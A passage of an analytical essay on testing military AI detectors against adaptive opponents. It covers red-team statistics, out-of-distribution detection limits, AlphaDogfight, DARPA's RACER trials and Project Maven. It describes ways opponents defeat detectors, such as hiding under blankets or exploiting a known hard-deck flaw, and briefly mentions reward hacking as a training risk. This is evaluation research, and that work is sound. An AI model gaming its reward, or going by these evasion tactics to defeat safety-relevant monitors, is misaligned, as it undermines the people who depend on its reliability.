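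The rule is valid only if the trials are independent and future approaches come from the same mix as those tested. If the 300 people were 285 walkers and 15 crouchers, the 1% bound applies to that mix. For crouchers alone, with only 15 trials, the exact calculation gives a bound of 18%. There were no trials of people under blankets, so their miss rate could be anything up to 100%, and testing ten thousand more walkers would not narrow that range.

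Medicine has the same problem with side effects. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a detector, the equivalent of a thorough search is a red team that is trying to win. If a red team fails 300 times, its members probably succeed less than 1% of the time when they choose their tactics as they did in the trial. A more inventive team could do much better. The red team's result is still stronger evidence than 300 clean walks, because its members were looking for a weakness, but how much stronger depends on their skill, which the formula leaves out.

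### Why a model can be confident and wrong

If nobody can list every tactic in advance, the software might at least raise an alarm whenever an image is unlike its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest methods treat a low confidence score from the model as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

A classifier's confidence, however, only compares the labels it can choose from. A classifier for cats and dogs divides 100% between "cat" and "dog", whatever the picture shows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane that happens to have the features the model uses to tell the two animals apart. The model may label it a dog with 99% confidence. A person detector has likewise learned what separates people from scenery in its training footage. A man crawling under a grey blanket may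 have almost none of the features it associates with people and many of those it associates with rocks, so it confidently classifies him as scenery.

Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with several methods that use a model's confidence to detect unfamiliar images. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. *CORE* (2026) likewise notes that a method using only the model's outputs cannot detect an unfamiliar input that produces a confident answer.

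Other methods measure how far a network's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images. They fail when the network never needed to learn what distinguishes the new images from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a standard distance method scored 0.537 at detecting that the dogs were unfamiliar, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

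An obvious fix is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a model for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Performance improved slowly with model size. Even the largest model had an error of more than 5% that no method using its features could remove, because those features did not distinguish some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

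Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed. That is fair if the aim is to test reliably whether an input is new, but a sentry robot could still benefit somewhat from an unreliable test. If the second alarm caught 40% of people under blankets, independently of the first, detection would rise from 0.05 to 0.43 (1 − 0.95 × 0.60). But the 40% is an average over unfamiliar things, and the enemy would look for something among the 60% that the alarm misses. False alarms are a more immediate problem. If 5% of familiar images set off the second alarm, at 10 images a second it would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour.

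### Lohn's case for testing outside the training data

Even a system that detected every unfamiliar input would still need a way to respond. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, and that a military system with no working communications may have nobody to hand it to. A system that cannot hand over control has to act on the unfamiliar input itself, so certifiers need to measure how well it performs outside its training distribution as well as how well it detects such inputs.

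Lohn proposes grading test conditions by their distance from the training data, perhaps with labels as simple as "near" and "very far". Certifiers would estimate how often the system will encounter each grade and set the performance required for it. This is sensible and fairly inexpensive for natural conditions. A test team can blur, darken and partly cover images by known amounts to find where the detector stops being useful before soldiers use it.

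Lohn also altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and ran them through five standard image classifiers without retraining the classifiers. Accuracy mostly fell gradually. All five were less accurate with many small patches than with one large patch covering the same area, which is a problem for a camera looking through leaves or snow. Lohn concluded that AI was less brittle than its reputation suggested, and he thought its ordinary error rate was a bigger obstacle. One failure in 1,000 hours is near the lenient end of aviation standards, but software that judges ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to meet it. The best image classifiers at the time were wrong on more than 1% of images.

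That calculation counts every wrong image as a system failure, which is too strict for a sentry that captures hundreds of images of each intruder. The finding of gradual decline also does not apply to every model. Zimmerli and colleagues found that two of the models they tested stayed accurate under faint patterns, then got sharply worse as the patterns became more opaque. Six human volunteers averaged above 93% accuracy at every opacity level.

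Lohn measured how performance declined along ten directions that he chose himself, but an enemy will look for the direction in which it falls fastest. He largely sets attacks aside, arguing that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid and nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. The comparison works for civilian products, which laws and locked garages protect. A sentry robot exists because people will try to defeat it, so its certifiers need both Lohn's graded tests and testers who actively try to get past the robot.

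### Whether the edge cases ever run out

Self-driving car engineers usually call out-of-distribution inputs "edge cases." They disagree about whether a developer can ever collect enough of them, and the same question applies to an enemy's tactics.

The pessimists' best argument is a calculation in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018). Koopman imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the company sees every kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, it sees only about 1% of them. After the company fixes those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so a billion miles of testing has barely reduced the danger. Collecting more data also gets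 more expensive because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes, each additional hour of driving is mostly common scenes.

Many surprises are also new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, contrasts a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The objects are the same, but the car should stop and then drive on in the first case and stay stopped in the second. He considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes, and adds that training a car on a known edge case may not fix the problem. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He thinks companies have tacitly accepted these limits by employing remote staff to help cars that can't handle a situation.

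The optimistic view is that broader data and larger models pick up more general patterns, so each improvement covers many cases nobody collected. This is possible in theory. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that error bounds based on the distance between two datasets can be far too pessimistic, because the datasets may be related at a deeper level even if they share no similar examples. A model that had learned how human limbs bend might recognise a somersault without having seen one.

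Some evidence supports it too. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models against six kinds of alteration and measured how often altering a picture made a model get it wrong after getting the original right. That rate fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, and by about 3 with each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models usually have more data, and once the researchers separated the two effects, data accounted for less than half a point. The best model failed on 10% of the altered pictures, compared with nearly 50% for some small ones. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many.

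So model size and well-chosen data seem to help a lot, and the quantity of data much less. But the 10% is an average over a fixed list of alterations, which nobody adjusted to target a particular model's weaknesses. The result is therefore good evidence that newer models cope better with accidental change, but only weak evidence about how they would cope with opponents who adapt.

Koopman is very probably right that edge cases never run out. In Koopman's arithmetic, each rare surprise does little harm because it happens only once in 100 billion miles, but an enemy who finds one can make it happen every night. Still, a developer doesn't have to fix all 100,000 surprises to protect a sentry robot, only those that an enemy can find, afford and exploit while being watched. If the remaining weaknesses all require a custom-built disguise and an hour of lying still, the robot is worth having despite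 them.

For accidental surprises, a developer can use the test log to tell which of Koopman's two worlds it is in. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. About 900 of those will be repeats if there are only 100 kinds of surprise, but only about five will be if there are 100,000 kinds. Many repeats are therefore evidence for the optimists' view, and very few are evidence for Koopman's.

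The best evidence about an enemy's tactics would come from many rounds of red-teaming and retraining the same detector. After each round, testers would record how long the red team took to find the next tactic that worked, what resources it required, and how often it succeeded. If the first tactic takes an afternoon and a blanket and the tenth takes six weeks and a workshop, that would support the view that better training is using up the easy tactics. If the tenth also takes only an afternoon and a blanket, the pessimists are right in practice, because an enemy can still find an easy way past the detector.

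## DARPA contests between machines and human opponents

In August 2020, a program flying a simulated F-16 fighter beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in AlphaDogfight, a contest run by DARPA. The pilot could fly however he liked, and the public could watch every fight online. Before the match, the program had gone through several rounds of testing and repair, unlike the robot at the traffic circle.

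### How the program prepared

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and wrote practice opponents for the eight competing teams. The simplest opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A better one had scripted responses to a few situations, such as slowing sharply when an aircraft closed in from behind, so that the attacker would overshoot. The best one learned by fighting earlier versions of itself instead of following a script.

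In this method, called self-play, the newest version of the program fights frozen copies of older ones, facing the stronger copies more often. When it wins often enough, the software adds a frozen copy of it to the pool and training continues. The true score is available only at the end of a fight, so an untrained program has very little feedback to learn from. APL therefore started with easier tasks and moved closer to the full dogfight each time the program reached the required win rate. Extra rewards during a fight can also speed up learning, but DeMay and colleagues warn that they make reward hacking more likely.

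The teams' opponents became less familiar as the contest went on. The teams received APL's opponents in advance to train against, so a good score against them partly reflected familiarity. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams faced only these opponents. They fought one another's programs in May 2020 and again in the August final, where the winner then fought the pilot.

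The winner was Falco, a program from a small company, Heron Systems. Heron trained it by reinforcement learning against a league of 102 other programs that differed in their flight patterns, rewards and network designs. Training took about five weeks and at least four billion examples, according to Aviation Week's report on the match, *DARPA*. The league was a sensible way to reduce the risk that a new opponent would do something Falco had never met. Ben Bell, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, said after the match that the league had made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent, including the human, according to Tech Monitor.

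That is true of whole matches but not of single fights. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Falco scored 213 kills against other programs and died 16 times, which gave it about 93% of the kills. It won the final against Lockheed Martin's program 16 to 4, so a good opponent could still shoot it down fairly regularly.

The trials had also exposed a serious weakness. In defensive situations, Heron's early programs flew into the "hard deck", the minimum permitted altitude, almost half the time. The obvious plan for an opponent who knew this would have been to take the fight low and wait for the program to hit the hard deck. Heron focused on fixing the problem before the final.

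### What each side could see

Both sides flew the same open-source computer model of an F-16, one against one, with guns only. The five fights started at different altitudes, with neither side in a better position. The program received the exact state of both aircraft, rather than readings from sensors that could miss the other jet or misjudge its distance. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

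The pilot, known only by his call sign, Banger, wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a chair with replica controls. APL designed his display to match the information the program received. It showed the range, the closing speed, the difference in height and an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft. But Banger had to read and interpret these, while the program received them as numbers it could use at once.

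AlphaDogfight tested how well a program could manoeuvre when it knew exactly where its enemy was. It did not test recognition, the task at which the Squad X robot failed. Banger could not have hidden from Falco, because the simulator gave Falco his exact position.

The simulator also replaced the gun with a cone, 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, pointing forward from each aircraft's nose. An aircraft took damage for as long as it was inside the other's cone. Bell said this spared Heron from teaching the program when to pull the trigger, a task for which training data would have been very sparse. The cone did its damage instantly, whereas a pilot firing real shells has to aim at where the target will be when they arrive.

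Falco won mostly with head-on attacks. It turned towards its opponent at the start, kept its nose on the target as the two aircraft closed, and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. If one degree is the cone's full width, the cone is about 52 feet across at 3,000 feet and 17 feet across at 1,000. Two jets approaching each other at 400 knots each would close from 3,000 feet to 500 in a little under two seconds, so a pilot who needs half a second to correct his aim could do so at most three times.

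Adjusting its controls more often would not necessarily have helped Falco. It did so about ten times a second, while many of its competitors seemed to do so about 50 times. Bell said the slower rate was part of a strategy that favoured smooth flying, and it required Falco to plan its path about three seconds ahead. When Falco and Lockheed's program flew nose to nose, both did damage, but Lockheed's aim slipped off the target for fractions of a second while Falco's stayed on, and this difference decided many of their fights.

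Air Force training rules forbid both parts of this tactic. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other, and they may not fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out shooting nearly head-on. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said both aircraft broke them routinely. Banger was therefore free to use the tactic too, but unlike Falco, he had habits built over more than 2,000 hours of flying the F-16 under such rules. He said he might not be comfortable flying into a position where he could hit something.

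In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) treats the head-on shots as evidence that AI can fight differently from people as well as better. He is right that the tactic was Falco's most interesting result, because nobody programmed it. Its value in a real aircraft is less clear, since it depended on exact positions, an instant gun and a simulator where nobody could die. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose his own engine.

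Some of the simplifications helped the human pilot. Falco stayed within the turning limits of a real F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Banger sat in a chair and avoided the forces of several times his body weight that he would have felt making those turns in a real aircraft. Falco also could not learn during the event, while Banger could change his tactics after every fight.

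### Banger's five attempts

Banger had watched the earlier rounds, so he knew about the head-on attack. He began with the standard manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn, and Falco shot him down quickly, usually as the two aircraft first passed each other. Verdict reports that after four losses he said the standard things were not working and that he would "change it up a little bit".

In the fifth fight, Banger manoeuvred sharply out of the plane in which Falco was turning and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This might have beaten Heron's earlier programs. Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit their old weakness, though the pilot may simply have wanted to try something new. Banger lasted longer than before, but Falco stayed above the hard deck and eventually shot him down.

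This is a rare public example of a human opponent trying to exploit a weakness that a program's developers had tried to fix. The fix worked, but he tried only once. A program that still hit the floor in one out of five low fights would have avoided it in that bout 80% of the time. Heron presumably had far better figures from its own simulations, but those measured how Falco behaved against other programs.

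Banger also seems to have been learning to stay alive, though there is no sign that he was close to winning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he survived longer in each successive round. If the length of a fight were unrelated to its order, five fights would each last longer than the one before only one time in 120 (1 ÷ 5!). The starting altitudes varied, which could account for some of the trend. DeMay and colleagues also say he survived the first few passes only in the last fight, so the earlier gains may have been small.

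For the score alone, the calculation used for the Marines gives a wide range. Let *p* be the pilot's chance of winning a fight:

(1 − *p*)^5 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.45

Banger's five straight losses rule out, at 95% confidence, only a win rate above about 45% in such fights. They do not show that he was a weaker opponent than Lockheed's program, which took 4 of the 20 kills in the final, because a pilot with the same 20% chance of winning each fight would lose five in a row about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

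The details of the fights are better evidence than the score. Banger never hit Falco, whereas Lockheed's program did damage even in fights it lost. A pilot nearly as good as Falco would probably have hit it at least once in five fights. On this evidence, Falco was a much better dogfighter than Banger under the contest's rules, at least against a pilot who had not fought it before.

The five fights lasted about ten minutes in total and could not show whether Banger could have found a reliable way to beat Falco. The Marines may have had six days to study their robot, and opponents who beat strong Go programs have needed many more attempts than Banger had. A useful follow-up would have let several pilots fight the same unchanged version of Falco for a week. Bell's claim of robustness would be much more convincing if they were still losing every fight on the last day.

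DARPA designed the match to earn the respect of a fighter pilot, and of fighter pilots generally, not to measure this. Javorsek states that goal in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The organisers staged the finals like a televised sports event, with a studio and expert commentators. Five quick wins were enough to meet that goal. Banger said afterwards that he could not claim to distrust the program's fine control or its ability to score kills.

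Before the pilot had flown, DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, said in his speech opening the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. That claim was too strong for a contest without sensors, missiles or a second enemy aircraft. Javorsek was more cautious, saying the program had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment".

### Why two scores are in circulation

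Scharre's article gives the score as 15–0 and does not explain the figure. DARPA's announcement, the organisers' paper and press reports from the time all give 5–0, which matches the five fights in the public broadcast.

The 15–0 figure may include bouts fought off camera. DeMay and colleagues give a slight hint of this when they conclude that the "top teams" showed they could beat "expert human pilots", since only one team and one pilot fought in the broadcast. But the plurals may just be loose wording, and 15–0 may be a mistake. The organisers' final report to DARPA might settle the matter, but it is marked For Official Use Only. DARPA also withheld Banger's name for security reasons. 5–0 is the figure to use until somebody explains the larger one.

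If Falco won 15 out of 15 fights, the upper bound on a pilot's chance of winning would fall from 45% to about 18%. That would be stronger evidence that Falco is better, but it still wouldn't show what a pilot could do after a week of practice.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

AlphaDogfight was a warm-up for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aimed to move such software from simulators to small drones and then to full-sized jets. The programme's main test aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a modified F-16. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the laboratory spent several million dollars to help modify it as part of a system for quickly testing new AI behaviours. In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force rode in an AI-piloted F-16 after weeks of preparatory tests, according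 to Johns Hopkins APL.

Real flight removes some of AlphaDogfight's simplifications. The air is turbulent, the controls respond with small delays, and a mistake can kill someone. These flights are a serious test of one kind of distribution shift, because a program that flies well only in its simulator would soon have problems. A safe flight with a senior official on board is evidence that the software can control the aircraft, but it gives no information about whether an opposing pilot could find a manoeuvre that defeats it.

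Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said in a statement from Edwards Air Force Base that every lesson from the work applies to any task you could give an autonomous system. That is plausible for lessons about changing flight software safely or about when a safety pilot should take over, but much less so for robustness against opponents, because learning to cope with enemy fighters teaches a program nothing about people hiding in cardboard boxes.

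In 2020, Javorsek said that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16. He expected the technology to appear first in uncrewed aircraft and as a more advanced autopilot.

### RACER and the hunt at Fort Knox

DARPA's recent work with ground robots has put less emphasis on contests. The agency began RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) in 2021 to develop software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle across rough country at least as fast as a person would, without GPS or a map prepared in advance.

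DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) explains how the software handles places it has not seen. It predicts what probably lies ahead from what it has already observed, much as a driver at the top of a hill expects the road to continue. When something does not fit, such as a badly parked car beside some traffic cones, it slows down and relies more on its sensors. This is a reasonable response to unfamiliar input, but slowing down would not help a sentry robot recognise an intruder. An enemy who learned what makes the vehicle slow down could perhaps use it to keep the vehicle in the open for longer.

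The programme manager, Stuart Young, also said that retraining a model for a new environment now takes a day instead of weeks. He was describing retraining for new terrain. Retraining that fast would also help a good deal against an adaptive adversary, because a new trick would stop working sooner, but developers would first have to notice that something had got past the vehicle and collect examples of it before the day's retraining could start.

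RACER vehicles have taken part in at least one exercise with live opponents. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy in a force-on-force exercise at the National Training Center in California used them for long-range reconnaissance. The soldiers being scouted had good reason to look for the vehicles. Young said such a vehicle could go 12 or 15 kilometres into hostile territory in place of human scouts. DARPA's account includes a sergeant's praise for the system, but not the number of opposing positions the vehicles found or how often the other side spotted them first.

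The demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 went further, because the robots hunted for targets. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces. According to the Army, as reported in the Spanish outlet OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, this was the first complete test of the system, from a satellite image to vehicles on the ground. About two dozen military and government visitors watched.

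The exercise began with a simulated tip based on satellite pictures, and an operator sent four vehicles to the area. One went ahead, carrying a drone in a closed box, while the other three waited. Halfway up a hill, the lead vehicle detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. The last vehicle came forward as the first reached the top of the hill. The Army's photographs include one of a damaged mock enemy vehicle.

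The machines did the driving, detecting and tracking themselves. Jason Gregory of DARPA stressed that they did not "pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. For each detection, the operator received a cropped image from the vehicle and decided how to respond.

Human approval guards against false alarms, because an operator who sees a picture of a bush can refuse to fire at it. But the operator only receives images of things the machine has already picked out, so approval does not help with missed detections. The Squad X robot reported none of the eight Marines. If it had sent its detections to an operator for approval, even someone skilled at spotting people under boxes would have had no pictures to judge.

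The cropping also matters because the clue to the Marines' box was its movement along a road, and a tight still image could leave out both the road and the movement.

Developers could lower the detection threshold so that the vehicles report doubtful targets and the operator sorts them out, but this works only while the operator can keep up. In a hypothetical case, four vehicles that each raise 250 false alarms an hour at the lowest threshold would send the operator 1,000 useless pictures an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The operator would probably start rejecting or approving pictures without looking at them properly.

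The target at Fort Knox was a mock vehicle, which could not watch the robots and decide to hide. The event was therefore a demonstration in the Pentagon's usual sense. It showed that vehicles, drones, software and operator could complete a planned sequence together. That is difficult, and the result is useful, but one success in one attempt is weak evidence that they could reliably repeat even that sequence.

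Tom's Hardware, relaying DARPA's account, reports that testers think the vehicles are ready for many other missions, including carrying food and ammunition. After five years of work on off-road driving, they may well be ready for supply runs. Hunting people who do not want to be found is harder, and the Fort Knox run did not test it. DARPA has scheduled another trial for December 2026, with serving soldiers. It would be much more informative if some of them played the enemy and were free to choose their own tactics. If all of them operate the robots, the trial will mainly show whether soldiers can use the system.

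### What the humans were free to do

| Trial | What the machine received | What its opponents could do | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad X game | Data from its sensors, though nobody has said which were on | Approach in any way they could think of | None of eight Marines detected |
| AlphaDogfight | Exact position and movement of both aircraft | Fly a simulated F-16 in any way it allowed, in five fights | Machine won 5–0 |
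| RACER at the National Training Center | Data from its own sensors | Act as a live force within the exercise rules | No score |
| RACER at Fort Knox | A tip from satellite images and data from its own sensors | Nothing, since the target was a mock vehicle | One simulated hit |

The Marines and Banger both took part in free play, but the Marines could use anything they found lying about, while Banger had only a stick, a throttle and rudder pedals. His tactics could be unusual, but he could not introduce a new kind of object or action, and Falco had practised against billions of combinations of the same controls. Tim Grayson, a DARPA office director, said the agency chose dogfighting because it is a "closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn really well.

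The simulator did not give Banger the kind of freedom the Marines had. He could not release decoys, jam the enemy's radar, bring a second aircraft, or refuse to fight until Falco ran low on fuel, so the 5–0 result doesn't show how Falco would have coped with these tactics.

Under Banger's rules, the robot would have had every Marine's exact position in its data and would not have needed to recognise anyone. A few lines of code that raised an alarm whenever somebody came within ten metres would have caught all eight, whether or not they were in the box.

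The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether machines in general can cope with unpredictable people. The trials differed in the task, the sensors, the amount of training and how freely the opponents could act, so nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. An experimenter could separate two of these factors fairly easily by rerunning AlphaDogfight with position estimates from a simulated camera instead of exact positions. If Falco still won nearly every fight, its skill at manoeuvring would matter more than its perfect information. If it began to lose to pilots who hid in the glare of the sun, much of its 5–0 win would be due to the simulator.

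## Reports from military use and from war

In war, the enemy is as free to act unpredictably as the Marines were at the traffic circle, and has far more reason to do so. But nobody counts the targets a system misses. An outsider would need to know four things to judge a detector from its combat record: how many real targets were in view, how many the system reported, how many of its reports were false, and how anyone determined the correct answers. Public sources rarely include more than one or two of these.

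Officials and reporters have still revealed a fair amount, mostly about how camera angles, jungle and snow change a system's input without anyone trying to deceive it. There is much less evidence on deliberate deception.

### The Air Force program that was 90% confident

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

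The 90% Simpson cited was the program's confidence in its answers when it got about a quarter of them right, not its score before the change. The article says only that the program had performed well under perfect conditions, so the size of the fall is unknown.

The mismatch worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did. Of every 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, a well-calibrated program gets about 900 right, but this one would have gotten about 250. If the wrong answers scored as high as the right ones, an analyst could not have removed them by raising the confidence threshold.

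Simpson blamed the training data, and the change of angle is the obvious explanation, because a missile seen from above has a different outline. But the sensor and the number of missiles changed too. If the program had learned to report only one missile per picture, it would find just 25% of the missiles in pictures of four, even if it recognised that one perfectly every time. Simpson's remarks neither support this explanation nor rule it out. To separate the causes, the testers would have needed to try all eight combinations of old and new sensor, angle and number of missiles.

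The usual fix is to collect more varied training images. This is harder for an air force than for a car company, because an air force can't easily photograph Chinese and Russian missiles from every side, as a car company can with pedestrians. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

Simpson is credible because he was volunteering bad news about his own service. But he gave no number of images, no scoring rule and no name for the program. His account is good evidence that a recognition program can fail badly while reporting high confidence after a change of viewpoint and sensor. It doesn't show how often that happens, and it describes an experimental program from 2021 that may have no successor in use.

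### Maven away from the desert

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The name now covers two things. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the algorithms that recognise objects from the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The platform puts the algorithms' detections on a map with data from many other sources, 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024. An officer using it may find a target through an intercepted radio signal, so the platform's successes may not be due to image recognition.

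The best-known accuracy figures are for object recognition. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

"Identified correctly" could mean that Maven found 60% of the objects present, or that 60% of its labels were right. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), *The Economist*'s review of a book about the project, reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, if Maven found 60% of the military vehicles in a hypothetical area of 100 square kilometres containing 50 of them, it would report 30 real vehicles and 1,000 false ones, so about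 3% of its detections would be real. If instead 60% of its labels were right, ten wrong labels per square kilometre would imply 15 right ones, or 1,500 real objects in the same area, which is a lot for open country. The two figures may well come from different versions of the software, so they should not be combined into one score.

The 84% figure for human analysts is also unclear. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book, told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. Someone evidently measured one later, but the public doesn't know whether the analysts saw the same images as the software or how long they had for each. The time matters because an analyst who beat the software by 24 percentage points with five minutes per image would be little help with a thousand images an hour.

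Drops in performance from one place to another are easier to interpret, because they compare the same software in different conditions. According to *The Economist*'s review, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, Manson said, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks that had lost their turrets, so they could not help judge whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

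They then began to recover. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly giving the Ukrainians locations found with Maven's help, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

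More data could correct for this shift, because snow does not change in response to a detector, but the correction came late. Manson pointed out that an army that wants AI to speed up the first days of a war needs algorithms already suited to the place and to the enemy's weapons. Retraining also takes a lot of work, because one Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures. The project's early labellers, volunteers from the armed services, got so fed up that some wrote expletives on the images.

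The figures for 2022 and 2024 are now out of date, and the newer public evidence on accuracy consists mostly of descriptions rather than numbers. Since 2023 the Pentagon has collected many pictures of Chinese vessels, and the team has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

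She was blunter about recognition software on the drones themselves, saying in a podcast by Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American autonomous drones she investigated. But some of the reasons she gave could make a project fail even if its detector worked. Algorithms arrived late, connecting them to different drones was difficult, and some manufacturers preferred their own software.

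Nearly all of this comes from Manson's reporting. *The Economist* and Kraus were reviewing her book, and the interviews promoted it, so they don't independently confirm her account. Her reporting is much stronger evidence than one officer's anecdote because she drew on hundreds of interviews and spoke to opponents as well as supporters. But Kraus wonders whether the project's leaders sometimes gave Manson a curated view.

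### Targets that people had missed

The same reporting contains cases where Maven did better than people, but its first field trial, in Somalia in 2017, began badly. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analyzed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered as it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

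The project sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. They discussed, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on his shoulder. Then, during a live raid, the algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had noticed. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage, according to Kraus.

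Both facts can be true, and together they suggest how a mediocre detector can be useful. Suppose the later figures of 60% and 84% are shares of objects found. If the software and the analyst missed things independently, together they would find

1 − (0.40 × 0.16) = 0.936

or about 94% of the objects. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a well-hidden man is hard for both of them. It would also cost the analyst time, since someone has to check every false detection. But the software does not need to beat the analyst to help. It only needs to catch some of what the analyst misses.

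In another case, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This comparison is fairer than most because the analyst and the software had the same pictures. But the team presumably chose this video because a person had been slow, which favours the software. A fair test would include videos where the analyst reacted at once. It would also count how often the software mistook objects for people, since it had labelled trees as people in Afghanistan in 2018.

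Reports from later operations mostly give totals. OODA Loop, quoting Bloomberg, describes an exercise at Fort Liberty in which American soldiers struck a tank, the first time they had hit a target located and identified by an AI program. It adds that Maven's algorithms later located rocket launchers in Yemen. On its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine. These reports suggest that the system had some use, but they don't show whether Maven found 10% or 90% of the launchers in Yemen.

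A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, three men were driving through a nearby village in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of the third, a farm labourer who said they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

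This would count as a success in a test of vehicle detection, because there was a vehicle, but such a test doesn't measure whether the passengers were fighters. Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that Maven made strikes safer. That is a reasonable answer to people who claim it did, but it is weak evidence that the algorithms caused the increase, since the pace of the campaign and the choice of targets could also have changed.

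### Camouflage and automatic guidance in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk from September 2024, Scharre describes the Ukrainian response, which developers call the "autonomous last mile". The pilot flies the drone by radio until a target is in view, then locks on to it. Software steers the drone the rest of the way, so jamming the link no longer stops it.

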